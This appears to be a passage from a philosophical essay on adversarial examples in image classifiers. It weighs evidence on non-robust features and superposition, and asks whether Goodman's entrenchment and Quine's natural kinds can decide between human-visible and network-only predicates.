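Buckner admits that "artefact" is hard to define. Engineers often use the word for unwanted effects of processing, and what is unwanted depends on the purpose. J. J. Abrams deliberately put lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film to suggest a bright future, so Buckner says that they are not artefacts. The Gibbs overshoot might likewise help someone who wants to time heartbeats from an electrical recording, because it accentuates sudden changes, but it would be dangerous for someone setting the voltage of a pacemaker.

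This relativity comes from the word "unwanted", and defining artefacts by their origin avoids it. If an artefact is a pattern that the instrument helps to produce, then Abrams's flares were artefacts even though he liked them. But this definition covers too much. The colours we see would be artefacts, because they depend on our eyes as well as on surfaces, and Buckner brings up the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. Everything in a network's last layer would also count, including whatever responds to a gibbon's ears, because processing helps to produce it all.

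It may be better to ask what someone takes the pattern to indicate. The overshoot is an accurate sign of where the jump is but a false measure of the signal's height. On this view, calling a pattern an artefact means that someone who reads it in a particular way mistakes an effect of the processing for a property of the input. The purpose still matters, but only because it determines how people read the pattern.

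### Comparing four kinds of learner

The most thorough comparison of methods so far is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that if non-robust features are real properties of photographs, learners with very different goals should be able to use them. They compared four kinds:

- A supervised learner predicts the label of each picture, as in the 2019 experiments.
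- A contrastive learner gets no labels. It learns to give similar internal descriptions to altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops.
- A masked learner fills in parts of the picture that the researchers have hidden.
- A diffusion learner removes random noise that the researchers have added.

The researchers built two training sets with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mainly robust features and one mainly non-robust features, both taken from supervised networks. After each learner had trained on one of these sets, they fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal descriptions and tested it on ordinary photographs. Some learners do better than others on any data, so they measured relative usefulness:

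accuracy after training on the features alone ÷ accuracy after training on the original pictures.

The score for each set of features is its worst case, the lowest of its four ratios. The table gives these scores for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Features in the training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
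| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

The non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet had a ratio of 0.645 for the supervised learner alone. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not real features of the images.

The low scores are still above zero. On CIFAR-10, guessing gets 10% of the photographs right, so a ratio of 0.307 is better than guessing for any learner that gets more than a third right after normal training.

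The comparison also disadvantages non-robust features. In the non-robust set, each picture looks like a photograph unrelated to its label, and only a faint added pattern matches the label. A learner without labels doesn't need to learn that pattern, because it can describe, complete or clean up the picture using what is plainly visible. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label. The three learners without labels could therefore do badly on the non-robust set even if the faint patterns were real.

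A less prominent experiment in the same paper largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs and added faint patterns that made a learner of one kind respond as it would to a particular photograph. They gave each resulting image that photograph's label and trained all four kinds of learner on these images. The table shows the percentage of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs that each learner then classified correctly.

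| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive learner | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked learner | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion learner | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

The supervised learner had the labels, and no visible photograph competed with the patterns, but it learned little from patterns with which a contrastive learner reached 60%. This is better evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion than their headline numbers. The patterns from the masked learner are an exception, because the contrastive learner did almost as well with them as the masked learner did.

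Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs and poorly between kinds of learner, even when the design was the same. The researchers concede in an appendix that this divide is not absolute. Perturbations aimed at the full contrastive objective reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they simplified the objective so that the search only pushed a picture's internal description away from the original's, accuracy fell to 33.2%. Poor transfer can therefore be partly due to the choice of objective.

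The robust features gave little protection against a strong attack. With a limit of 4/255, supervised networks trained in the ordinary way on "robustified" pictures got only 3.5% right, and contrastive ones got 0.2%. Crawford and colleagues found a similar weakness in their replication.

Many non-robust features look like artefacts of a particular way of learning when judged by Buckner's comparison test, but the test cannot rule out that they are real patterns which only some learners can detect. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what inside the network produces the response.

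### How interference arises

The best-developed proposal about the cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic suggested this possible explanation in 2022.

1. The activity of a network layer is a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many researchers think that the network represents each feature, such as "striped" or "has a wheel", by a direction in that space.
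2. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, the activity of the layer is the sum h = Σ aᵢvᵢ.
3. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more features than that has to let some directions overlap.
4. To find out how strongly feature j is present, later layers in effect project the activity onto vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

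vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum running over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the correct reading. The second is interference, which comes from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ.

Suppose a layer with 200 dimensions stores 401 features, spread out as evenly as possible. Any two features then typically overlap by about 0.05, positive or negative. If ten other features are fully present in an ordinary picture, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference with "gibbon" is about 0.05 × √10 = 0.16. The network can learn to ignore readings that small.

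An attacker can do much better by changing each of the 400 other features by only 0.05, upwards if its overlap with "gibbon" is positive and downwards if it is negative. The contributions then all have the same sign and add up to 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as strong a reading as a real gibbon would give, even if none of these features is related to gibbons. Changing the gibbon feature itself by 0.05 would add only 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about linear classifiers, with pixels in place of stored features.

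### Evidence from toy models

Researchers can measure superposition exactly only in toy models, small networks whose features they choose. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarely present, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared. Across 30 models, perturbations generally did more damage to models with more superposition.

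They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension. In one pair of models that they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Vulnerability did not always track superposition, however. It dipped when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

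In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through m dimensions. Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could check that a perturbation had left the correct answer unchanged. For photographs, this check depends on human judgement.

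They proved that the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. A standard search found perturbations very close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.92 and 0.97. A search that follows gradients was bound to come close, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.

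Experiments that change the network provide better evidence. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, the network gave every class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone cannot explain this, because networks with five dimensions still got 33.5% right with twenty classes. This is the kind of test Buckner's proposal requires, since the task stays the same and the vulnerability disappears when the network has more dimensions.

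The toy classifier also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made certain pairs of features occur together, 33% transferred. When they imposed a pattern of co-occurrence on all the classes, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. An attack can therefore transfer almost perfectly even though most of the evidence in the perturbed input still supports its original class, because the networks share the interference that similar data induced in them.

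Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposed that the network stops storing its non-robust features, so it has fewer to pack in. He used the same toy model but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four settings he tried. Networks with ordinary training dropped none at two of the settings.

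The set-up almost guarantees this very clean result. The perturbations were a tenth of the average size of the inputs, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. A network can't reconstruct features when the perturbation is at least five times their size, so it loses little by ignoring them. Elimadi acknowledges that his definition is only an approximation. His networks reconstruct their input and have no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means faint, rather than useful for classification but fragile. Still, these faint features really are in the input. If something similar happens in image classifiers, adversarial training removes real information along with the interference.

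### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can yet control the total superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition there, not the reverse. They used versions of ResNet18, an image network, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against perturbations of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they fitted sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but acknowledge that the error is a proxy.

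They also counted active features in ordinary and perturbed pictures, since an attack by interference should activate many features at once. In the last of the network's four stages, a search with many steps raised the count from 126 to 351. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda, raised it only to 128, though it had a larger effect in the early layers. An autoencoder may also need more features to describe any picture unlike those it was fitted to, so interference is not the only possible explanation for a higher count.

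Stevinson and colleagues looked for interference in vision transformers, a more recent design than ResNets. They inserted a layer with few dimensions just before the output and used the overlaps among the class directions to predict an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

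But the wider layer did not make the networks robust. The average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from about 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that limited capacity does not cause the vulnerability. The figures also imply that most of these networks' vulnerability does not come from class overlap in that layer. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but they did not measure it. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

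There is also direct counter-evidence. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reasoned that if superposition causes the weakness, adversarial training should always reduce it. They measured the effective number of features in a layer as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active features give F = 4, and a feature that is hardly ever active adds almost nothing. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

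When a network distinguished two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it could reduce the number by up to 60%. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many. Networks can thus become more robust while superposition increases.

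This does not contradict the measurements of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction on a demanding task. But it counts against the simple claim that more superposition means more vulnerability. Supporters can reply that the arrangement of the features matters more than their number. The dip for features in opposite pairs suggests this, and Stevinson and colleagues show that two networks with the same number of classes and dimensions can be open to different attacks. The reply is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody can determine the full arrangement of features in a large network.

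### Rival concept, mistake or neither

Suppose the altered panda gets its label by interference, so that the perturbation slightly changes hundreds of stored features unrelated to gibbons, and their overlaps add up to a strong reading for "gibbon". No one has shown that this happens in GoogLeNet. If it does, it would be odd to say that the network has a rival concept that includes the altered panda, because the pictures labelled this way would have little in common except their effect on the network. To specify those pictures, one would have to list the overlaps between the network's stored features, which comes close to describing the network itself.

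"Mistake" fits better, and the reason doesn't depend on human labels. The interference formula separates aⱼ, the true strength of a feature, from the reading, which also includes interference. In the toy models of Gorton and Lewis, training penalises any difference between the two, so a strong reading for an absent feature is an error by the standard of the network's training task. In a real network, however, nobody knows aⱼ independently, so the disjunction problem returns. Someone could insist that the feature is whatever the reading measures, including interference.

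The effect can be both an artefact and a mistake. Someone who takes a lens flare in a photograph for a second lamp has made a mistake, and the flare explains why. Buckner's category of artefact is an alternative to signal and noise. All three describe where a pattern comes from, which is a separate question from whether the network's label is correct.

The category is still useful because it shows how networks can share a systematic error without a foreign concept behind it. Perturbations that transfer between networks are harder to dismiss as accidents than those Nakkiran designed to fool a single network. The toy classifier shows that transfer does not guarantee that a perturbation corresponds to something real in the photographs, although that was a natural inference before the work on interference.

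One objection is that the category is too broad. A defender can call a pattern an artefact of one network if it fails to transfer, and an artefact shared by similar networks if it does transfer. Li and colleagues' results add artefacts of a way of learning. Calling a pattern an artefact is only informative if the claim comes with a prediction about which change to the processing will remove it. The superposition hypothesis came with such a prediction, which held in the toy classifier. But in the vision transformers, removing most of the overlap between classes left the networks almost as easy to fool.

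Another objection is that the contributions of the data and the network may not be separable. In the toy classifier, features that often occur together shape the arrangement of the classes, which determines the interference. Vision transformers trained from different random starts also had similar overlaps, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. Interference therefore carries some information about which things resemble one another, so it is partly a fact about the photographs.

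This may help explain the result that interference explains least well, the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained by training on perturbed photographs with the wrong labels. If the perturbations only exploited overlaps between unrelated features, it is hard to see how a new network could learn from them to recognise ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they don't test this experimentally. The result would also fit a mixed account in which networks store many faint but real features, as in Elimadi's model, and the crowding produces the interference. The strong reading for "gibbon" that an attacker gets by pushing hundreds of these features at once would then be an artefact, even though the features themselves are signal. Researchers could test this by repeating the wrong-label experiment in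 a toy classifier, where they know exactly which features are in the input and how much of each reading is interference.

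## Entrenchment as a criterion

Calling a pattern an artefact is a claim about its origin, but Goodman's own criterion for a good predicate is past use, regardless of origin. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he proposed that "green" is a better predicate than "grue" because people have projected it far more often.

### The rules

Goodman's rules cover hypotheses of the form "all Fs are Gs". At any given time, such a hypothesis is:

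- supported, if people have examined at least one F and found it to be G
- violated, if they have found an F that is not G
- exhausted, if no unexamined Fs remain, so there is nothing left to predict

Only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted remain candidates. Two of them conflict if they make incompatible predictions about an unexamined case. In *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Dorst (2014) describes entrenchment as the tiebreaker in such conflicts. A hypothesis of the form "All Fs are Gs" overrides another if its F or its G is much better entrenched than the rival's, and its other predicate is at least as well entrenched.

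Goodman sorts hypotheses into three classes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. A hypothesis is projectible if it is still a candidate and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is unprojectible if it is not a candidate or is itself overridden. If two conflicting hypotheses are both candidates and neither is overridden, both are "nonprojectible", and the theory doesn't determine which to project.

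Someone projects a hypothesis by adopting it when some of its instances are known and others are not. Merely using a word doesn't count as projection. Philosophers have written "grue" many thousands of times, but almost nobody has used it to predict the colour of a stone.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes entrenchment as a history of successful use, but Goodman counted projections whether or not they succeeded. Success could not have distinguished "green" from "grue" anyway, because if someone had projected "grue" from the beginning, every prediction they checked before t would have come true.

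A predicate can also be well entrenched without much history of its own. Goodman held that "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched", so predicates with the same extension share a history. The French "vert" shares the history of "green" insofar as the two words apply to the same things.

A predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a parent, which is a predicate that applies to whole classes, including the class that the first predicate picks out. For example, "marble in bag B" has hardly any record of past projection, but "bagful of marbles" applies to the class of marbles in bag B, and people may often have projected hypotheses about bagfuls, such as that each bagful is uniform in colour. Goodman let inherited entrenchment decide between predicates only when their own records are about equal.

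Before t, the rules give this result for the emeralds:

| | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | Yes | Yes |
| Violated | No | No |
| Exhausted | No | No |
| Record of "emerald" | Long | Long |
| Record of the colour predicate | Long | Almost none |
| Verdict | Overrides its rival | Unprojectible |

The verdict depends entirely on the fifth row. Once t has passed, evidence can decide between the hypotheses. In 2014, Dorst used a colour-change version of "grue" and set t at the start of 2020. Emeralds did not turn blue that January, so his grue hypothesis is false, and no one needs entrenchment to reject it. But anyone can define a new "grue" with a later date, and the evidence will again fit both hypotheses.

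### Two hypotheses about dog pictures

Imagine a collection of dog and cat photographs in which every dog photograph contains a faint pixel pattern D and every cat photograph a faint pattern C. People cannot see either pattern, and a small perturbation can replace one with the other. Two hypotheses fit the collection:

- Shape: every picture with a dog's shape is a dog picture.
- Pixel: every picture with pattern C is a cat picture.

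They conflict over a picture that has both a dog's shape and pattern C. An attacker produces such a picture by perturbing a photograph of a dog.

Before anyone has labelled such a picture, both hypotheses are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. "Dog picture" and "cat picture" are about equally entrenched, so the decision depends on "has a dog's shape" and "has pattern C". People have recognised animals by their shapes throughout history, and nobody has ever projected pattern C. The shape hypothesis therefore overrides the pixel hypothesis. (Once people label perturbed pictures by what they see, those labels violate the pixel hypothesis directly.)

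Pattern C could be as well entrenched as "has a cat's shape" only if the two predicates had the same extension. They apply to the same natural photographs. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses Goodman's strict requirement of extensionality, and he did not believe in merely possible things. If nobody ever made a perturbed picture, the two predicates would therefore apply to all the same pictures, and he would have had to give them the same entrenchment. The hypotheses would not conflict either, since their predictions would be the same for every picture. So the rule favours shape only if someone, at some time, makes a picture that has the shape without the pattern, or the pattern without the shape.

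The example also leaves out the exceptions found in real data. Real non-robust features only correlate with the label, so some natural dog photographs would contain pattern C and violate the pixel hypothesis. A photograph of a dog-shaped cushion would violate the shape hypothesis. On a strict reading, these counterexamples rule out both hypotheses before their records of past projection are compared. Applying the theory to real classifiers requires replacing "every" with "nearly every", and Goodman gives no rule for how many counterexamples such a hypothesis can have before it must be rejected.

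### Whose record counts

Entrenchment favored shape because the record was a human one, so the result is a matter of convention. The labels record what people call dogs and cats, and people go by how the animals look. Entrenchment would still have favored shape if pattern C had been the better guide to which animal was in front of the camera.

Perturbations often transfer between networks, so many networks seem to respond to the same fragile patterns. If their classifications count toward entrenchment, patterns like C also have a record of past projection.

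The length of that record depends on what one counts. If every label were a projection, anyone could entrench a predicate overnight by running one program in a loop. Counting each trained network as one adopted hypothesis would be closer to Goodman's idea. But engineers can train a thousand networks on demand and choose which kind to train. Adversarially trained networks, for example, would add little to the record of pattern C. Human practice is much harder to manufacture, which makes its record more stable but not necessarily better.

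The networks' records may not be combined so easily in any case, because two predicates share a record only if they have the same extension. Two networks trained from different random starts will classify some pictures differently, so their classes of "cat" pictures will differ. Relaxing the rule to pool nearly identical classes would also pool "has pattern C" with "has a cat's shape", since they differ only on perturbed pictures, and the two predicates' records could then no longer be compared.

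Dorst raises the more basic difficulty that past use doesn't settle which class anyone has been projecting. Everything people called "green" before t was also grue, so the history of the word fits both classes. Pointing at green things doesn't show which class is meant, because they are grue too, and a description uses further words whose extensions are open to the same doubt. According to Dorst, Goodman could not give the natural answer that human minds are alike and pick out the same classes, because he denied that the classes have any distinguishing feature for minds to respond to. He concludes that relying on each person's own record instead leads to Kripke's question of what makes it true that someone meant plus and not quus.

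Goodman wrote that every explanation has to take something as already clear, so he could reply that ordinary speakers' use of "green" is clear enough. Dorst objects that this choice is arbitrary, since the doubts about which classes people use are the same as the doubts about which classes nature follows.

I would side with Goodman about people, at least for practical purposes, but his reply does not carry over to networks.

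Researchers disagree about the extension of a network's feature, so it can't be assumed from the start. The network's classifications of natural photographs fit shape and pattern equally well. Researchers can also run networks on perturbed pictures before any person labels them, and many networks would answer "cat". This is good evidence about which class a network's label picks out, and better than anyone has about a speaker's use of "green". But it shows what networks do when probed, and Goodman counted only projections that had already happened.

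### Whether a network projects at all

Goodman required a hypothesis to be explicitly adopted, meaning that someone formulates it and predicts how further cases will turn out. A classifier does part of this, since it has a stock of examined cases and gives definite answers about new ones. But it doesn't formulate a hypothesis, and it has no term for pattern C. The only predicates involved are labels such as "cat", which engineers attached to its outputs.

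The restriction to projective uses matters a good deal here, although Dorst thinks little depends on it because Goodman himself admitted that it was inexact. If any regular response to a class of things counted as use, a thermostat's switching would entrench "warmer than 20 degrees". But if only the explicit adoption of a hypothesis counts, image classifiers have no record of projection at all.

The strict reading seems right for Goodman, but the networks' classes can still enter the record, because people project them. When a laboratory relies on a classifier to sort new slides, its staff adopt a hypothesis such as "all slides that this network marks as cancerous are cancerous". They have checked some of the slides and not others, so this is a projection in Goodman's full sense. The predicate "marked as cancerous by this network" has the same extension as the network's class, including any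 deviant part. Ordinary reliance on the network can therefore entrench a deviant extension, even if nobody knows which pattern lies behind it.

### Description and justification

The most common complaint is that Goodman described which predicates people favour without explaining why they should favour them. Dorst distinguishes identifying the acceptable inductions from justifying them, and says that Goodman offered the first while most philosophers want the second.

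Goodman did not accept that describing induction and justifying it were separate tasks, since he thought agreement between rules and accepted inferences was the only justification possible. Even so, not every description is acceptable. The rule "project only projectible predicates" picks out the right inductions, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't already know which predicates are projectible. People are supposed to be able to count a predicate's past projections without first knowing whether it is projectible.

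He also argued that rival criteria tacitly depend on habit. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a single picture can represent green at all times, while a picture of grue needs green paint for times before t and blue paint for times after it. Goodman replied that black and white cross-hatching could represent grue throughout. Anyone who rules out cross-hatching because it is an unusual way to represent a colour is relying on custom, and might as well rely on the custom of using "green".

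This strategy works less well against Frank Jackson's 1975 proposal. Jackson rejected "all Fs are Gs" if every examined F also had a property H and we know that those Fs would not have been G without H. The examined emeralds would still have been green if nobody had examined them before t, but they would not have been grue. Dorst replies on Goodman's behalf that we judge what would have happened by imagining the situation most similar to the actual one, and that someone who spoke of "grue" from childhood would have a different idea of similarity.

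We can apply Jackson's test to the photographs by taking H to be "unperturbed". The dog photographs would have kept their shape if someone had perturbed them, but they would have lost pattern D. So the test rejects "all dog photographs contain pattern D" before anyone labels a perturbed picture. Anyone can confirm this by perturbing a copy of the file and measuring it, without having to imagine a similar situation. But the test detects that the pattern is fragile, which was part of its definition, and a fragile pattern may still be an excellent guide to natural photographs.

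Dorst points out that entrenchment cannot support itself. A hypothesis is "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before t, or unprojectible and the time is later. Up to t, the evidence that well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible is equally evidence that they are protoprojectible. Preferring "projectible" because it has a longer record of use would assume the entrenchment rule that the evidence was meant to support.

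Defenders can accept this, since Goodman never promised an outside guarantee. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of "Valid Induction"* argues that discoveries about the psychology of projection may help adjust the rules but cannot replace entrenchment. By the same reasoning, discovering which features networks tend to use would explain their predictions without making them good inductions.

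Pattern C's poor record is therefore weak evidence about how well it predicts, since people have not used the pattern because they cannot see it. Its predictions have to be tested. Reynolds takes this approach to AI benchmarks. He keeps Goodman's problem but does not treat entrenchment as sufficient, and asks instead for evidence such as samples of the new cases, deliberate variation of suspect features, and replication on new systems or sites.

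One of his examples shows how entrenchment could mislead. A model's success on a legal test could be described as "general legal reasoning" or as "answering legal questions about supplied text". The two descriptions agree on every test item but may differ on a request that requires finding current law. "Legal reasoning" is much better entrenched because people have long projected it when judging lawyers and students. Goodman's rule would therefore tend to favour the broader claim about the model because of how the term has been used to judge people.

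### New predicates

Goodman recognized that always choosing the better-entrenched predicate might seem to prevent science from adopting new ones. He mentioned "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" as useful new predicates that nobody should exclude merely for being new.

His main reply is that entrenchment matters only when hypotheses conflict. Suppose a network finds a faint pattern P in slides of diseased tissue where pathologists had no visible sign to go by. The hypothesis "All slides with P are diseased" then has no established rival to override it, whereas pattern C had to compete with the shapes of animals.

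However, a rival hypothesis is easy to construct. Let Q be a pattern found in healthy slides, and say that a slide has P\* if it is examined before t and has Q, or is not examined before t and has P. Every P\* slide examined so far is healthy, which supports "all slides with P\* are healthy". If a slide with P is not examined before t, this hypothesis implies that it is healthy, and the original implies that it is diseased. "Healthy" and "diseased" are equally entrenched, and P and P\* are both new, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. By Goodman's definitions, both are nonprojectible.

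Parent predicates can break the tie. If P is a kind of texture, then "kind of texture" is a parent of P. People have often projected hypotheses about kinds of texture, for instance that each species of wood has its own. The slides with P\* do not share a kind of texture, so P\* inherits no entrenchment from that parent, and P is better entrenched.

This result seems sensible, and it suggests that a new feature can gain acceptance under Goodman's theory only if researchers connect it with a family of predicates that people already use. A pattern that they can specify only by reference to one network's parameters may have no such family. The theory would then give no reason to prefer it to its grue-like rivals, however well it had predicted so far.

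### Relativity to a community

If a community had always projected "grue", then "grue" rather than "green" would be entrenched there. Its members would be right, by Goodman's rule, to expect blue emeralds after t on the same evidence that leads us to expect green ones.

Goodman accepted that projectibility depends on the language people use and have used. He held that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones", not that they became entrenched because they were already right. He attributed the original choice of predicates to chance and habit, and rejected Quine's suggestion that evolution had guided it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry connects this with his later view that there are many right descriptions of the world and no neutral reality beneath them.

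Entrenchment is relative to a community's habits, but we can use it to choose only among hypotheses that the evidence has not violated. The first green emerald found after t would therefore refute the grue-speakers' prediction. In his later work, Goodman also required simplicity, coherence and continuity with earlier descriptions. But none of this helps to settle the two communities' disagreement before t, when they have the same evidence and expect different things.

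Classifiers that learned from human labels are only weakly comparable to a community of this kind with pattern C as its "grue". Grue-speakers have their own word and their own practice of applying it, while these classifiers use "cat" because people supplied it, and their training penalised every departure from human usage on the training pictures. Learners that train without labels would be a more independent community, but in the comparison by Li and colleagues they generally made poor use of the fragile patterns taken from supervised networks. So far, patterns like C have their best claim to a record of past projection among the networks that people trained to follow human usage.

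## Human similarity as a criterion

Goodman thought that chance and habit had settled which predicates people first projected. W. V. Quine attributed much of this to evolution. In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), he argued that people are born with a sense of which things resemble one another, and that natural selection has fitted this sense to the regularities of the world. On this view, if a predicate seems natural to us, that is some reason to project it, apart from its long record of use. This reason does not apply to a faint pixel pattern that only networks respond to.

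### Innate similarity and natural selection

Quine argued that animals must have some standard of similarity before they can learn. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will later respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all things seemed equally alike to it, no new situation would count as a repetition of an old one, and it could never form a habit.

He used this standard to say which predicates are projectible. Similar things form kinds, and a predicate is projectible if it applies to all and only the members of a kind. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one, even if both emeralds in the second pair are grue, so "green" picks out a kind and "grue" does not.

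That leaves open why human judgements of similarity should match the regularities in nature. Quine answered that creatures whose inductions keep going wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing", while the survivors passed on standards of similarity that had worked.

One objection to Quine's appeal to evolution is that the theory of evolution itself rests on induction. Quine accepted this circularity because he thought philosophy cannot justify science from outside science. He wanted to explain why induction works as well as it does, and he did not try to meet Hume's demand for a guarantee.

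The riddle also raises a harder objection to Quine's appeal to natural selection. Suppose that some of our ancestors had sorted things by grue, with a date t that is still to come. Everything green that they met was also grue, so they would have picked the same fruit as their neighbours and raised as many children. Natural selection could not have removed them, because it acts only on what has already happened. One reply, which seems right, is that such creatures probably never existed, since an eye that sorts by grue needs a clock as well as pigments. But on this reply, the simplicity of the mechanism explains what Quine used selection to explain.

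Pictures raise the same difficulty. Our ancestors never saw photographs perturbed using a network's gradient. They did have to recognise animals in fog, at dusk and in dappled shade, which may have favoured relying on shape, but success in those conditions is only indirect evidence about perturbed pictures.

Quine thought that science revises our innate sense of similarity. Colour is very noticeable to us and helps us find food, but scientists often treat it as superficial. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how a person's sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and again with science, until it reaches "the remoter objectivity of a similarity determined by scientific hypotheses". One of his examples was the marsupial mouse, which zoologists group with the kangaroo even though it looks much more like an ordinary mouse. He expected a mature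 science to give up the general notion of similarity altogether. A chemist, for example, can compare two substances by their molecules without asking whether they are alike in some further sense.

### Science with features that nobody can see

Buckner emphasizes Quine's remark that science would eventually "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal". He classifies non-robust features as unnatural by Quine's standard because people do not notice them. But he also reads Quine as a pragmatist who recommended trusting our sense of similarity only because it had proved useful. If a science could predict and control more with features that only networks detect, a consistent follower of Quine should accept their use.

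Buckner's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that quickly folds into a characteristic shape. Cyrus Levinthal estimated that an unfolded chain has about 10¹⁴³ possible arrangements, so it cannot find the right one by trying them in turn. Scientists' models of the energies that make a fold stable are easy enough to understand, but their accuracy seemed to have reached a limit. In 2018 AlphaFold, a deep learning system from DeepMind, won the field's regular prediction contest on its first entry. Buckner says its predictions were 15% more accurate than those of the expert groups.

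He speculates that such systems succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints", patterns spread over the whole chain that are too complicated for humans to grasp. If so, the same sensitivity that lets an attacker fool an image classifier might also let a network predict protein folds.

Buckner offers this as a supposition. The study he cites for the fingerprints is about finding them on the surfaces of proteins, which is a different problem from predicting how a chain folds. He also gives no evidence that the fingerprints are fragile, as non-robust features are by definition. A pattern can be useful and beyond human grasp without being fragile, so the example supports the general idea of a good foreign predicate much more than it supports applying that idea to the features behind adversarial examples.

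Even a reliable foreign predicate might disappoint scientists. Some philosophers hold that a successful explanation has to give somebody a sense of understanding, and a prediction based on a pattern that no one can grasp doesn't do that. Buckner replies that intelligibility to humans is only one of the qualities that make an explanation good, along with precision, factual accuracy, insensitivity to background conditions, and fit with established theory. Scientists might accept less intelligibility in return for more of the other qualities.

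People can understand things they cannot see. Physicists, for example, understand magnetic fields well because they can measure them and state the laws they obey. Quine's mature science includes many such things. The worry about explanation therefore applies only to patterns that lack a usable description. For those patterns, Buckner's reply is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to fit a pattern into established theory if we cannot say what it is.

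### Do people respond to the same patterns?

Buckner's argument assumes that people do not respond to the patterns that change a network's label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by trying to make perturbations that would work on people. They could not compute the gradient of a brain, so they relied on transfer from networks to people. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, some of which had an added input layer that blurs an image towards its edges, as the eye does. In the main test, they changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 18 times the limit for the panda. People could see the perturbation, but with enough time they still generally recognised the animal.

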